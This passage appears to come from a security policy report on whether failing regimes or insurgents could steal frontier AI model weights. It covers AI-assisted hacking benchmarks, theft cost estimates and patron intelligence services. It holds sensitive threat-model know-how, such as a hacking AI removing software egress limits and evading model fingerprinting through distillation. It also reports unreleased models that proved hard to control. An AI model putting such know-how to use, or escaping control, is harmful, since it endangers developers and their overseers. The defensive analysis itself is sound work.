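The more dependable option is to download an older model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testing. A long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model tested, and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that did about as well. But GLM-5.2 tended to stall about a third of the way through The Last Ones.

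Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, was better. TechInformed reports that it completed a simulated network attack and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the gap seems to come less from a lack of hacking knowledge than from unreliability over a long operation. That is a serious weakness for stealing model weights, because the thief has to complete many steps in a row without alerting the developer.

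OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one that hacks as well as Astra will appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This is a rough projection, because AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the big jumps that closed models have made since April 2026. If an open-weight model does catch up, a rebel movement could use it without anyone's permission, and no developer could switch it off.

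### Do defenders gain as much?

AI developers have an advantage over almost every other possible victim because they have the strongest models first, without safeguards, and can use them to search their own networks for weaknesses before any thief has a comparable tool. AISI did something similar on a test version of its research platform. In two weeks, its staff and a range of frontier models found several real problems, including a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Software makers are also fixing flaws at a record rate.

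Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Companies are reluctant to let a defending agent act by itself because a mistake may lock out employees or cut off customers, whereas an attacking agent that makes a mistake can often try again. AI providers' safety filters can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to investigate the July break-in. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within months, but many won't manage it.

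Chismon is probably right about the average company. The leading AI developers are harder to judge, because they have better tools than their attackers and keep the weights in only a few places. But OpenAI had those tools in June 2026, and when its monitoring raised an alert, the people who received it decided to let the test continue. Better models won't help a developer much if its staff treat warnings this way, and a company that constantly runs hacking tests will see a lot of warnings.

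### What software can't supply

Besides supplying labour, an OC4 operation can use a state's agents, get people into buildings, tap communications and protect its staff from arrest, but AI provides little of this.

A model can help recruit or plant an insider by writing a friendly message to an engineer or a convincing job application. It can't offer the engineer safe passage to a hostile country, or supply the years of employment history that a developer would check before giving a new employee access to the weights. RAND already rates OC3 attackers highly for bribery and extortion, so AI can add less there.

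*Physical access.* Someone still has to enter the building to plant a device, open tamper-resistant hardware or carry out a disk. AI could explain what to do once inside, but that doesn't help a rebel movement that has nobody near the data centre.

Intercepting a company's communications requires either control of a telephone company or cable, or equipment close to the target. An AI model may help sort through the recordings, but only after someone has made them.

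State hackers can work from home for years without fear of the local police. A failing regime can offer this protection only until it falls, and most rebel movements can't offer it reliably. Running AI agents may add to the legal risk, because a group that rents computing power for them leaves payment records and activity logs that a court may be able to obtain from the provider.

Some defences also don't depend on outwitting the attacker, such as the hardware limits on outgoing data in RAND's SL4 benchmark. At SL3 the limit may be only in software, and a hacking AI that takes over the right machine might be able to remove it.

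AI could make a bigger difference to how long a theft takes. Assad's government fell in eleven days. At human speed, that is only enough time for an amateur operation, but GPT-6.2 Astra could do 17 runs of median length, one after another. A real AI company has a larger network than Zero Energy and staff who respond to alarms, so a real attack would probably take weeks rather than hours. Still, a government with a capable model ready might no longer have to start long before its leaders are desperate.

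### Re-grading OC3

The two middle columns of the table below are this report's estimates, not RAND's. They use RAND's scale and, like RAND, assume the victim is an average technology company. The cautious estimate assumes that the attackers have open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, while the victim uses newer models to find and fix its own flaws. The generous estimate assumes that the attackers have several months' use of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and that the victim hasn't improved its defences.

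| Vector | OC3 (RAND) | OC3 with AI, cautious | OC3 with AI, generous | OC4 (RAND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital access to isolated networks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The score for less secure copies rises even in the cautious case, because AI tools are very good at persistent searching. The NCSC says they can find a forgotten key in minutes, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The zero-day scores stay the same in that case, because the victim's newer models should find many of the flaws first.

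The theft described earlier has three steps: deceive an employee, widen the access, and find a less secure copy. At the bottom of each band, the chance of success rises from 26 percent to 38 percent in the cautious case and 51 percent in the generous one, which equals RAND's figure for OC4. All of these figures would be lower against a leading developer.

On the cautious assumption, AI makes an OC3 group faster and cheaper but doesn't raise it above OC3, and a developer that fully meets SL3 should usually stop it. On the generous assumption, the group hacks like an OC4 operation but has no more agents, physical access or legal protection than before. SL3 isn't designed to stop hacking at that level, so an embattled actor would have a real chance of getting the weights without a patron. The cautious assumption looks closer to the truth in December 2026, because the strongest models are still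 behind safeguards and the open-weight ones tend to fail on long operations. That may change by mid-2027.

Dave Banerjee, who has written about AI security, thinks that AI might help weak actors enough for them to steal model weights, but that states would remain the greater danger. His claim about weak actors depends on how soon the generous assumption comes true. His claim about states is easier to accept, because they can use the same models and usually have more computing power to run them. An OC4 operation with a $10 million budget could spend $1 million on AI, which is an OC3 group's entire budget, and still have its hundred specialists and the backing of a state.

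## Why steal weights when strong models can be downloaded?

An embattled actor that wants a capable AI model can download one today for free. Stealing a model would gain it only the capabilities the free one lacks, and on the latest measurement the best closed model is about three months ahead. For most purposes, that lead does not justify an OC4 operation, which takes a hundred people, about a year and up to $10 million.

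### How far behind are the free models?

The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the files on Hugging Face for anyone to run. Other recent releases include GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, Mistral Large 4 from France, and Amazon's Ergo.

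*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. By the same measure, Ergo was 177 days behind.

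The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch.

Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026, or eight points on its own index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. On some coding tests, there is nearly no gap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on one such test, against 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

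All these figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. It also notes that faulty hosting can have the opposite effect, making an open model look worse than it is. If the factor of two applied to Raschka's figure, the true gap would be about six months.

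### Renting the best model

An actor that finds the free models too weak can pay for a closed one, through an ordinary account or a front company that hides its identity. The times in this table are rough estimates, except those for the thefts, which come from RAND.

| Option | Time before first use | What it provides | Can the developer refuse requests or end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Days | A model about three months behind | No |
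| Ordinary account | Minutes | The latest public model | Yes |
| Front company | Weeks | The latest public model, with larger volumes | Yes |
| OC3 theft | Several months, if it works | The developer's model at that moment | No |
| OC4 theft | About a year, if it works | The developer's model at that moment | No |

Renting a strong model is cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $10 per million output tokens, half what Claude Opus 5.5 costs. Ignoring the smaller charge for input, the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation would buy about 500 billion output tokens from Opus 5.5, far more than a militia's staff could read.

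A developer can close a front company's account, but it has to notice the deception first. Much of what a government or armed movement would want from a model also looks harmless, such as translating documents, fixing software, planning supplies and drafting speeches. Either group can send those requests to the closed model and use a downloaded model on its own machines for the requests the closed one would refuse. Stolen weights would then help only with work that the closed model refuses and the downloaded model can't do.

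The range of tasks that require a closed model may be narrow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures tasks by how many hours they would take a person. Both kinds of model could handle tasks of less than eight hours, and neither could handle tasks of more than twelve. Only the tasks in between required a closed model, and open models could do those about four months later. Newer models have since raised both limits, but a closed model is still needed only for tasks that fall between them.

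A stolen model also needs computing hardware and skilled staff, as does a downloaded one of the same size.

### When does theft begin to pay?

A thief who starts a year-long OC4 operation in December 2026 has to target whatever model the developer will have in December 2027, without knowing what it will be or where the company will keep it. If downloadable models stay three months behind, one will match the developer's best December 2026 model by March 2027, nine months before the operation ends.

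Suppose the operation costs the full $10 million and has an even chance of success, which is generous against a leading developer. The stolen model doesn't improve after the theft but the free ones do, so with a gap of *g* months, the thief's lead starts at *g* months and shrinks to zero over the next *g* months. Each expected month of lead costs $10 million ÷ (0.5 × *g*). The total advantage, counting both the lead's size and its duration, grows with the square of the gap.

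| Gap at the moment of success | Expected cost per month of lead | Months of lead per month of work | Total advantage, compared with a three-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $6.7 million | 0.25 | 1 |
| 6 months | $3.3 million | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 9 months | $2.2 million | 0.75 | 9 times |
| 12 months | $1.7 million | 1 | 16 times |
| 18 months | $1.1 million | 1.5 | 36 times |

If stolen weights would give only a three-month lead over downloadable models, theft looks like a bad bargain. Al-Shabaab, with an income of a little over $8 million a month, would have to value each month of that shrinking lead at most of its monthly income, when it could get an equally good model by waiting three months. With an 18-month lead, each month would have to be worth only about an eighth of that income, and the lead would last longer than the theft took to carry out. Nobody knows what a better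 model is worth to a movement at war, so the break-even point can't be calculated exactly, but theft probably becomes worthwhile at a lead of between nine and twelve months.

The Houthis could afford even the $6.7 million, but they would also have to find a hundred specialists, who could instead spend that year hacking Saudi ministries with a free model.

A regime or insurgent group willing to accept long odds might try a cheaper operation. An OC3 operation costs at most a tenth as much as an OC4 operation, so with a 5 percent chance of success it would be as good value as an OC4 operation with a 50 percent chance. But the OC3 operation would still take months.

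The option of selling the weights doesn't add much reason to steal them. A buyer can download the free models too, so it would pay only for the stolen model's lead over them, and the price would drop every month as that lead shrank.

### Models that nobody can rent

This assumes that the thief takes a model the public can already use. Developers also have stronger, unreleased models, which a thief couldn't get through a front company or a download. If such a model were six months ahead of the public ones, the total gap would be about nine months, roughly the point at which theft becomes worthwhile.

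It is uncertain how far ahead they are. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was making heavy use of Model 2, an unreleased model that showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. The lead seems to have been small at that point. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts it at about 1.5 points over Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, with a wide margin of error. If eight points correspond to four months, 1.5 points correspond to about three weeks. Model 2 did better on 449 real research problems from inside Anthropic, scoring 62.8 percent against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

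By November the lead had apparently grown. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. These sources are anonymous and didn't give the lead in months, but there is public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

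Mills also reports a debate about keeping future frontier models permanently inside the companies. If that happened, open-weight models could catch up with every model on sale while the private models pulled further ahead. The published gap between open and closed models would then shrink even as the private weights became more worth stealing.

An embattled actor would have to learn that such a model existed, which may not be very hard. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an accidental data leak in March 2026 had revealed Anthropic was testing a new model it called a "step change". Running the stolen model safely would be harder. According to Mills's sources, the companies' own researchers have found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, so a regime with a handful of engineers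 might not be able to control one either.

This is the best reason to steal weights when strong models are free to download. It applies most to a large state that wants to speed up its own AI research, and less to a movement that wants help with logistics or propaganda.

### Hacking, where months count

A lead of a few months may matter more in hacking than in most other work. Within one generation, OpenAI's models went from never beating the Zero Energy test network to beating it in every completed run. Open models are also further behind in hacking than in other areas. Barry puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October 2026, 6-7 months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

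But an embattled regime or insurgent group mostly wants to break into the phones of soldiers and the networks of ministries and companies in its own region, and free models can already do much of that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Few rebel movements have targets that would install such fixes before an attack was ready.

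The free models are also improving quickly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3, released in July, solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent three months later. Moonshot had deliberately left hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. An actor that wanted a model better at hacking than K3.1 Pro could download one from DeepSeek that solved 85.7 percent.

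Stealing weights to get a better hacking tool is also somewhat circular, because an actor able to break into OpenAI or Anthropic already hacks well enough for most of what it needs to do in its war.

### If the downloads stopped

Governments might restrict open-weight releases. Mozilla's report says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain frontier models for hacking risks, but it reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

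A ban on publishing weights couldn't recall the copies people already have, but it would stop the release of newer ones. If every developer stopped publishing weights in December 2026 and closed models kept improving at the same rate, the gap between open and closed models would grow from three months to twelve by September 2027 and eighteen by March 2028. A ban meant to keep strong models away from armed groups would therefore give those groups more reason to steal one.

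An American ban alone would do much less, because Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral aren't American. Developers are more likely to hold back particular skills, as Moonshot partly did with hacking. If they all did this, the gap could reach a year for those skills and stay at three months for everything else.

### Months left or years left

A regime that expects to fall can use a stolen model only after the theft is finished. Its advantage over free models then lasts until they catch up or the regime falls, whichever comes first. A regime with six months left gets nothing from an OC4 operation, or from an OC3 operation that takes the full six months, however far behind free models are. With 15 months left, it could finish a 12-month OC4 theft and use the model for three months, whether free models were three months behind or eighteen.

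Such a regime would do better to download a model this week and rent another through a relative's company abroad. That would change if AI agents cut the time needed for the theft to a few weeks. A regime with six months left could then use all of a three-month lead, and its leaders might care little about the cost.

A rebel movement that expects to fight for five more years has time to steal a model and use it before free ones catch up. But while free models are three months behind, it can wait and download an equally capable one without the risk. It would have a serious incentive to steal only if open-weight releases stopped or the best models stayed inside the companies, because waiting would then no longer get it a comparable model for free.

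## Would a foreign intelligence service steal weights for them?

A few foreign intelligence services could probably steal frontier weights, and have their own reasons to want them. They have much less reason to share the weights with a rebel movement or a government close to collapse. A service that had secretly broken into OpenAI or Anthropic would want to keep its access so it could copy the next model too, and each outsider who learned of the theft would make discovery more likely.

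### Which services could do it?

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to US government and private networks, and Russia a persistent and advanced one (ODNI 2026). RAND credits Russia with OC5 operations, and China almost certainly belongs in the same group. RAND cites an FBI director who implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. If only one in ten could work on stealing weights, they would fill 175 teams of 100 people, the size RAND assumes for an OC4 operation.

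North Korea probably reaches OC4. ODNI warns that the country's growing use of insiders threatens even well-defended targets. Gabbard (2026) told Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

Iran is harder to grade. Freilich (2024) reports in *The Iranian Cyber Threat* that some experts consider Iran a third-rate cyber power that mostly attacks poorly defended targets, while others place it near the top of the second tier. It reportedly spent more than $1 billion a year on cyber capabilities by 2016, about half as much as Britain. But ODNI says it struggled to defend against Israeli cyber attacks or respond to them during the June 2025 war. Israel and the United States attacked again in 2026, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died on 28 February. In March, Gabbard described the regime as intact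 but largely degraded, so it may soon need a patron itself.

*Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, a 2021 study by the London think tank IISS, sorted 15 countries into three tiers, with only the United States in the first. According to Verdict, the second tier included China, Russia, Britain, Canada, Australia, Israel and France, while Iran and North Korea were in the third. The study covered private companies as well as governments, so a country like North Korea can have excellent hackers and still rank low because its digital economy is weak.

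| Possible patron | IISS tier, 2021 | Likely best operation | Its own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Second | OC5 | A few months behind the best American ones |
| Russia | Second | OC5 | No known frontier model |
| North Korea | Third | OC4 | No known frontier model |
| Iran | Third | OC4 before the 2026 war, perhaps lower since | No known frontier model |

The countries most willing to back one side in a local war are often not the best hackers. ODNI names Egypt, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates among those that use arms supplies, proxy forces or their own militaries to influence nearby conflicts. Israel is the only one of the five that IISS ranked. The others might buy tools or recruit an employee, but no public evidence suggests they could mount an OC5 operation. The Emirates also expect to host a large OpenAI data centre, which they could lose if they stole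 from an American developer.

### What do these services want from AI developers?

No intelligence service is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights, but the motive is easy to see, especially for unreleased models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that China could use such models to strengthen its armed forces, find new software flaws and speed up its own AI research. Its engineers could also use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, which would partly make up for the American chips they can't buy.

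None of these motives involves a client, and they differ between countries. Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier that a stolen copy of a public model would gain them only a few months. Russia or North Korea would gain more but would find it harder to get enough chips to run the model at scale.

Chinese services have shown that they can do the kind of work a theft requires. In August 2025 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, and its partners warned of a sustained Chinese state campaign to gain long-term access to critical networks around the world. The Washington Times (2026) reports that five allied security agencies issued a notice in June about Chinese military intelligence officers who target government and military staff by posing as consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertising jobs online. The same approach could work on an AI engineer, who is probably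 used to messages from recruiters.

### Why distillation isn't theft of weights

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said the six had used billions of tokens in requests to American models since at least late 2024. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud services and resellers to hide who was sending them.

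A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, and developers commonly use it on their own models.

Distillation trains a second model on the first one's answers, so the original weights never leave the developer's machines. Limits on outgoing data that would stop a thief from copying several terabytes of weights would hardly affect distillation, because a billion tokens of English text take up only about four gigabytes. But the result is only a partial imitation, and making it takes chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from. RAND counts distillation as an attack vector because its study covers "mimicry" of a model as well as theft.

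The advisory provides little evidence about spies. It describes the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them. The campaigns may even be slight evidence against a secret theft, because a company that already had Claude's weights could query its own copy as often as it liked, without fake accounts. So Chinese intelligence had probably either not stolen these models by mid-2026 or not shared them with the six companies. A government that withheld stolen weights from its own AI industry would be even less likely to give them to a foreign militia.

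Several of the companies accused in the advisory publish their models' weights. If the agencies are right, a rebel movement that downloads one of these models already gets some of the abilities of Claude or GPT, and Beijing doesn't have to steal anything for it. This source may not last. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argues that companies relying on distillation may struggle as developers get better at detecting it.

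### What has Iran given its allies?

Iran has given its allies more documented cyber help than most patrons, so its record is a useful guide to what a client can expect. Freilich writes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards direct and support the cyber operations of Hezbollah and other allied groups. In *Iran 'giving Hezbollah cyber training' as it embraces digital warfare*, Stickings reports the IISS view that Iran has trained Hezbollah. Recorded Future's *Leaks and Revelations* (2024) describes the Quds Force, the Guards' foreign operations branch, as training its allies and transferring technology to them.

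Iran may also have shared access to networks. Microsoft's *Exposing POLONIUM activity and infrastructure targeting Israeli organizations* (2022) describes a group in Lebanon that attacked or broke into more than 20 Israeli organisations in three months. The group was active at several victims that hackers from Iran's intelligence ministry had already compromised. Microsoft offered one hypothesis, a "hand-off" in which the ministry lets an ally into a network it has broken into. It had moderate confidence that the group coordinated with the ministry, and it didn't identify the group as Hezbollah.

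A hand-off is the closest known parallel to a patron helping a client reach model weights, but it would be a strange way to use access to an AI developer. An intelligence service that had spent a year getting into Anthropic could copy the files itself, and would hardly let in a less careful ally. The Lebanese group controlled its malware through Microsoft's file-storage service, and Microsoft noticed and shut down more than 20 of the group's applications.

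Hamas seems to have received less useful help after its attack on Israel in October 2023. Microsoft found that an online persona run by Iran's intelligence ministry leaked personal data from an Israeli university on 8 October. The ministry may have picked that target because it already had access. Another persona, run by the Revolutionary Guards, presented power plant documents as a leak, though they had been public since June 2022. Iran used what it already had and presented it as support for the cause. If it did the same with AI, Hamas would get help from whatever models Iran already had.

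Nothing in this record resembles the theft of a large, closely guarded file for an ally. Iran provided training, tools and perhaps some access, all of which it could give without losing much. Freilich mentions a suspicion, for which there was no direct evidence, that Iran passed surveillance technology from Russia on to Hezbollah. If that happened, any patron would have reason to worry that technology it gives to one ally could end up with another.

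### Four ways a patron could help

| Arrangement | Who has the weights afterwards | What the patron gains | Main danger for the patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft at the client's request | Patron and client | A grateful or surviving ally | Losing its access to the developer |
| Passing on weights it has already stolen | Patron and client | The same, for almost no extra work | The client leaks or loses the files |
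| Running the model for the client | Patron only | Influence, and knowledge of the client's plans | Somebody recognises the model |
| Selling or leaking the weights | The buyer, or everybody | Money, or harm to the developer | Its advantage ends and the theft may come to light |

*Theft at the client's request* is the least likely of these. Any service capable of it would want the weights for its own government at least as much as the client does. If it hasn't stolen them yet, it has probably failed or decided that they aren't worth the effort, and a struggling ally's request will seldom change that. Even rich services have to choose their targets. RAND notes that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations worldwide in 2011. A request might make the difference if the patron was undecided or already had access to the developer. Otherwise, the client would have to survive the year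 or so that an OC4 operation takes.

Rather than steal weights for a client, China could more easily give it a Chinese company's model, perhaps one not yet on sale, and avoid a quarrel with Washington.

Passing on stolen weights takes almost no work, but it risks exposing the theft. A patron that stays hidden in a developer's network can copy each new model as it appears. If a client's carelessness reveals the theft, the developer will look for the intruder, and the patron may lose access to all later models. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each recipient has a 10 percent chance per year of giving the secret away. With one recipient, the patron has a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret for a year. With three recipients over two years, the chance falls to 0.9⁶, or 53 percent.

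The patron would feel safer sharing the weights once the model was out of date. But free models are only about three months behind, so by then the client could download something as good. An unreleased model would keep its lead for longer, but the patron would also want to keep it to itself for longer. The patron is therefore most reluctant to share the weights during the months when the client would benefit from them.

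Still, patrons sometimes hand over advanced technology despite such risks. In 1986 the United States began giving Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. American officials had hesitated for years, because an American weapon would expose their role and the Soviets might capture and copy it. They went ahead because they badly wanted the rebels to succeed, and later spent tens of millions of dollars trying to buy back unused missiles. A patron that cared as much about its client's war might give its client a model too, though it couldn't buy back the copies.

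*Running the model for the client* avoids most of these problems. The patron keeps the files on its own machines and gives the client an account, much as OpenAI does with its customers. The patron can read everything the client asks, so a militia that used the model to plan an offensive would reveal the plan to its patron. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, a client that used a billion tokens a month would cost the patron under $5,000. A newer model might cost several times as much and still be cheap compared with a shipment of weapons.

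The patron risks someone recognising the model. A developer could train its models to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase, and an agent with access to the client's account could try the phrase. The patron could lower this risk by distilling the stolen model and offering only the imitation. The imitation's weights would differ from the original's, and outsiders might think it was another model made by the kind of distillation described in the American advisory.

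The most plausible way for an embattled actor to benefit from a state's theft seems to be getting the model's help through that state, without ever having the weights. The state could cut off access as soon as their interests diverged.

*Selling the weights* makes sense only for a state that badly needs money, most likely North Korea. But even a $50 million sale would earn it only a fortieth of what its hackers probably stole in cryptocurrency in 2025. The buyer could also resell the weights to other customers before North Korea did.

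Individual intelligence officers might sell stolen weights without permission. Recorded Future found signs that companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards export surveillance and hacking technology to governments and non-state actors in the region, and that current and former Guards personnel probably lead this trade for profit. An officer with access to stolen weights could sell a copy for a large sum, while the state would suffer most of the political damage. A rebel movement might get frontier weights this way against its patron's wishes. The state could keep the files from most of its staff, but then fewer of its researchers could use them.

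*A public leak* would give an embattled actor the weights at the same time as everyone else, including its enemies. A state might leak them to ruin an American company or embarrass Washington. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. The group is still unidentified, though many people suspected Russia. Within a month North Korean hackers had used one of the tools in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals, and Russian hackers used it in another destructive attack in June. So a state's most valuable digital secrets can reach poorer countries without a patron deciding to help.

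### How costly would exposure be?

ODNI judges that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cooperate only selectively, mostly in pairs, and that they limit what they do together because they are wary of confronting the United States directly. China in particular wants a stable economic relationship with Washington. If these governments are careful about what they give one another, they will probably be careful about what they give a militia.

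Iran often hides its role by using hackers who appear independent, but this doesn't always prevent exposure. CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism* describes CyberAv3ngers, a group that claimed to be activists protesting against Israel's actions in Gaza. The US Treasury soon sanctioned six officials of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command for directing the group's attack. A client that suddenly had a model as good as Anthropic's best would attract at least as much attention.

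A client that falls can also expose its patron's secrets. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, Reuters reporters found an official Iranian plan for rebuilding Syria's economy in Iran's looted embassy in Damascus. When East Germany collapsed, the CIA obtained card files that helped identify people who had spied for East Germany's foreign intelligence service. Stolen weights on a captured server would be worse for the patron, because the victors would get both a working model and proof of the theft.

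Encryption would help only if the patron kept the keys abroad and the machines had to fetch them regularly. The client would then depend on the patron every day, so the patron might as well run the model itself. An ally that is losing its war may need the files most, but it is therefore among the worst places to put them.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Pakistan got centrifuge designs, one of the most closely guarded technologies of the 1970s, without a great power's spies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, German and Dutch consortium. Urenco used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines, to enrich uranium for power stations, but they can also enrich it for bombs. In 1974, after India tested a nuclear device, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. That autumn he spent 16 days at Urenco's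 plant in Almelo translating documents about its newer centrifuge from German. A colleague became suspicious and reported him, but Khan still left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and lists of suppliers.

This was an insider operation, which falls under OC3 in RAND's definitions. Khan volunteered, so Pakistan didn't have to find him. He worked for a contractor, and his employer let him see material more sensitive than his job required. All of this could happen at an AI company. A failing regime with one committed sympathiser among the people who handle the weights might not need a foreign service. The case is therefore a serious objection to the claim that theft is realistic only when a foreign service acts for a regime or insurgent group.

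However, weights are harder to carry off. Khan could copy drawings and remember what he had read, so his closest counterpart in AI is an engineer who takes research ideas. An engineer who wanted weights would have to get around the limits on outgoing data and would probably need a second person's approval.

Pakistan also had resources that most embattled actors lack. Its diplomats and agents bought parts across Europe and its programme had steady funding, yet it did not produce highly enriched uranium until the early 1980s. China later gave Pakistan substantial help with weapons design. A coup faction or a collapsing government could not have waited years for enriched uranium. Stolen weights would work much sooner, on any suitable machines, so in this respect theft by a weak actor is more promising with AI than with centrifuges.

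But Khan's designs stayed useful for decades. In 2025 Iran was still running thousands of centrifuges descended from an early Urenco model. Stolen weights, however, lose most of their value once a free model matches their performance.

Khan later went from buyer to seller, and from the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya. The network is a precedent for officers who sell a state's secrets for their own gain, though how much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed. Through it, Gaddafi's Libya, one of the regimes whose own hackers rate only OC2, bought technology it could not have stolen itself.

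The Khan network's sales also exposed China's apparent help to Pakistan. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme that December. The papers he surrendered included a bomb design from the network. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the design contained Chinese text and that investigators had traced it to China. China had apparently shared it with Pakistan about twenty years earlier, and the United States obtained it through Libya, a customer China hadn't chosen.

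Libya paid tens of millions of dollars and never got a working enrichment plant, because it needed thousands of precisely made parts that customs officers could seize. A buyer of model weights would need only the files and enough chips to run them. Inspectors could also remove Libya's equipment, which American aircraft flew to Tennessee in 2004, but no government could be sure of finding every copy of a resold frontier model.
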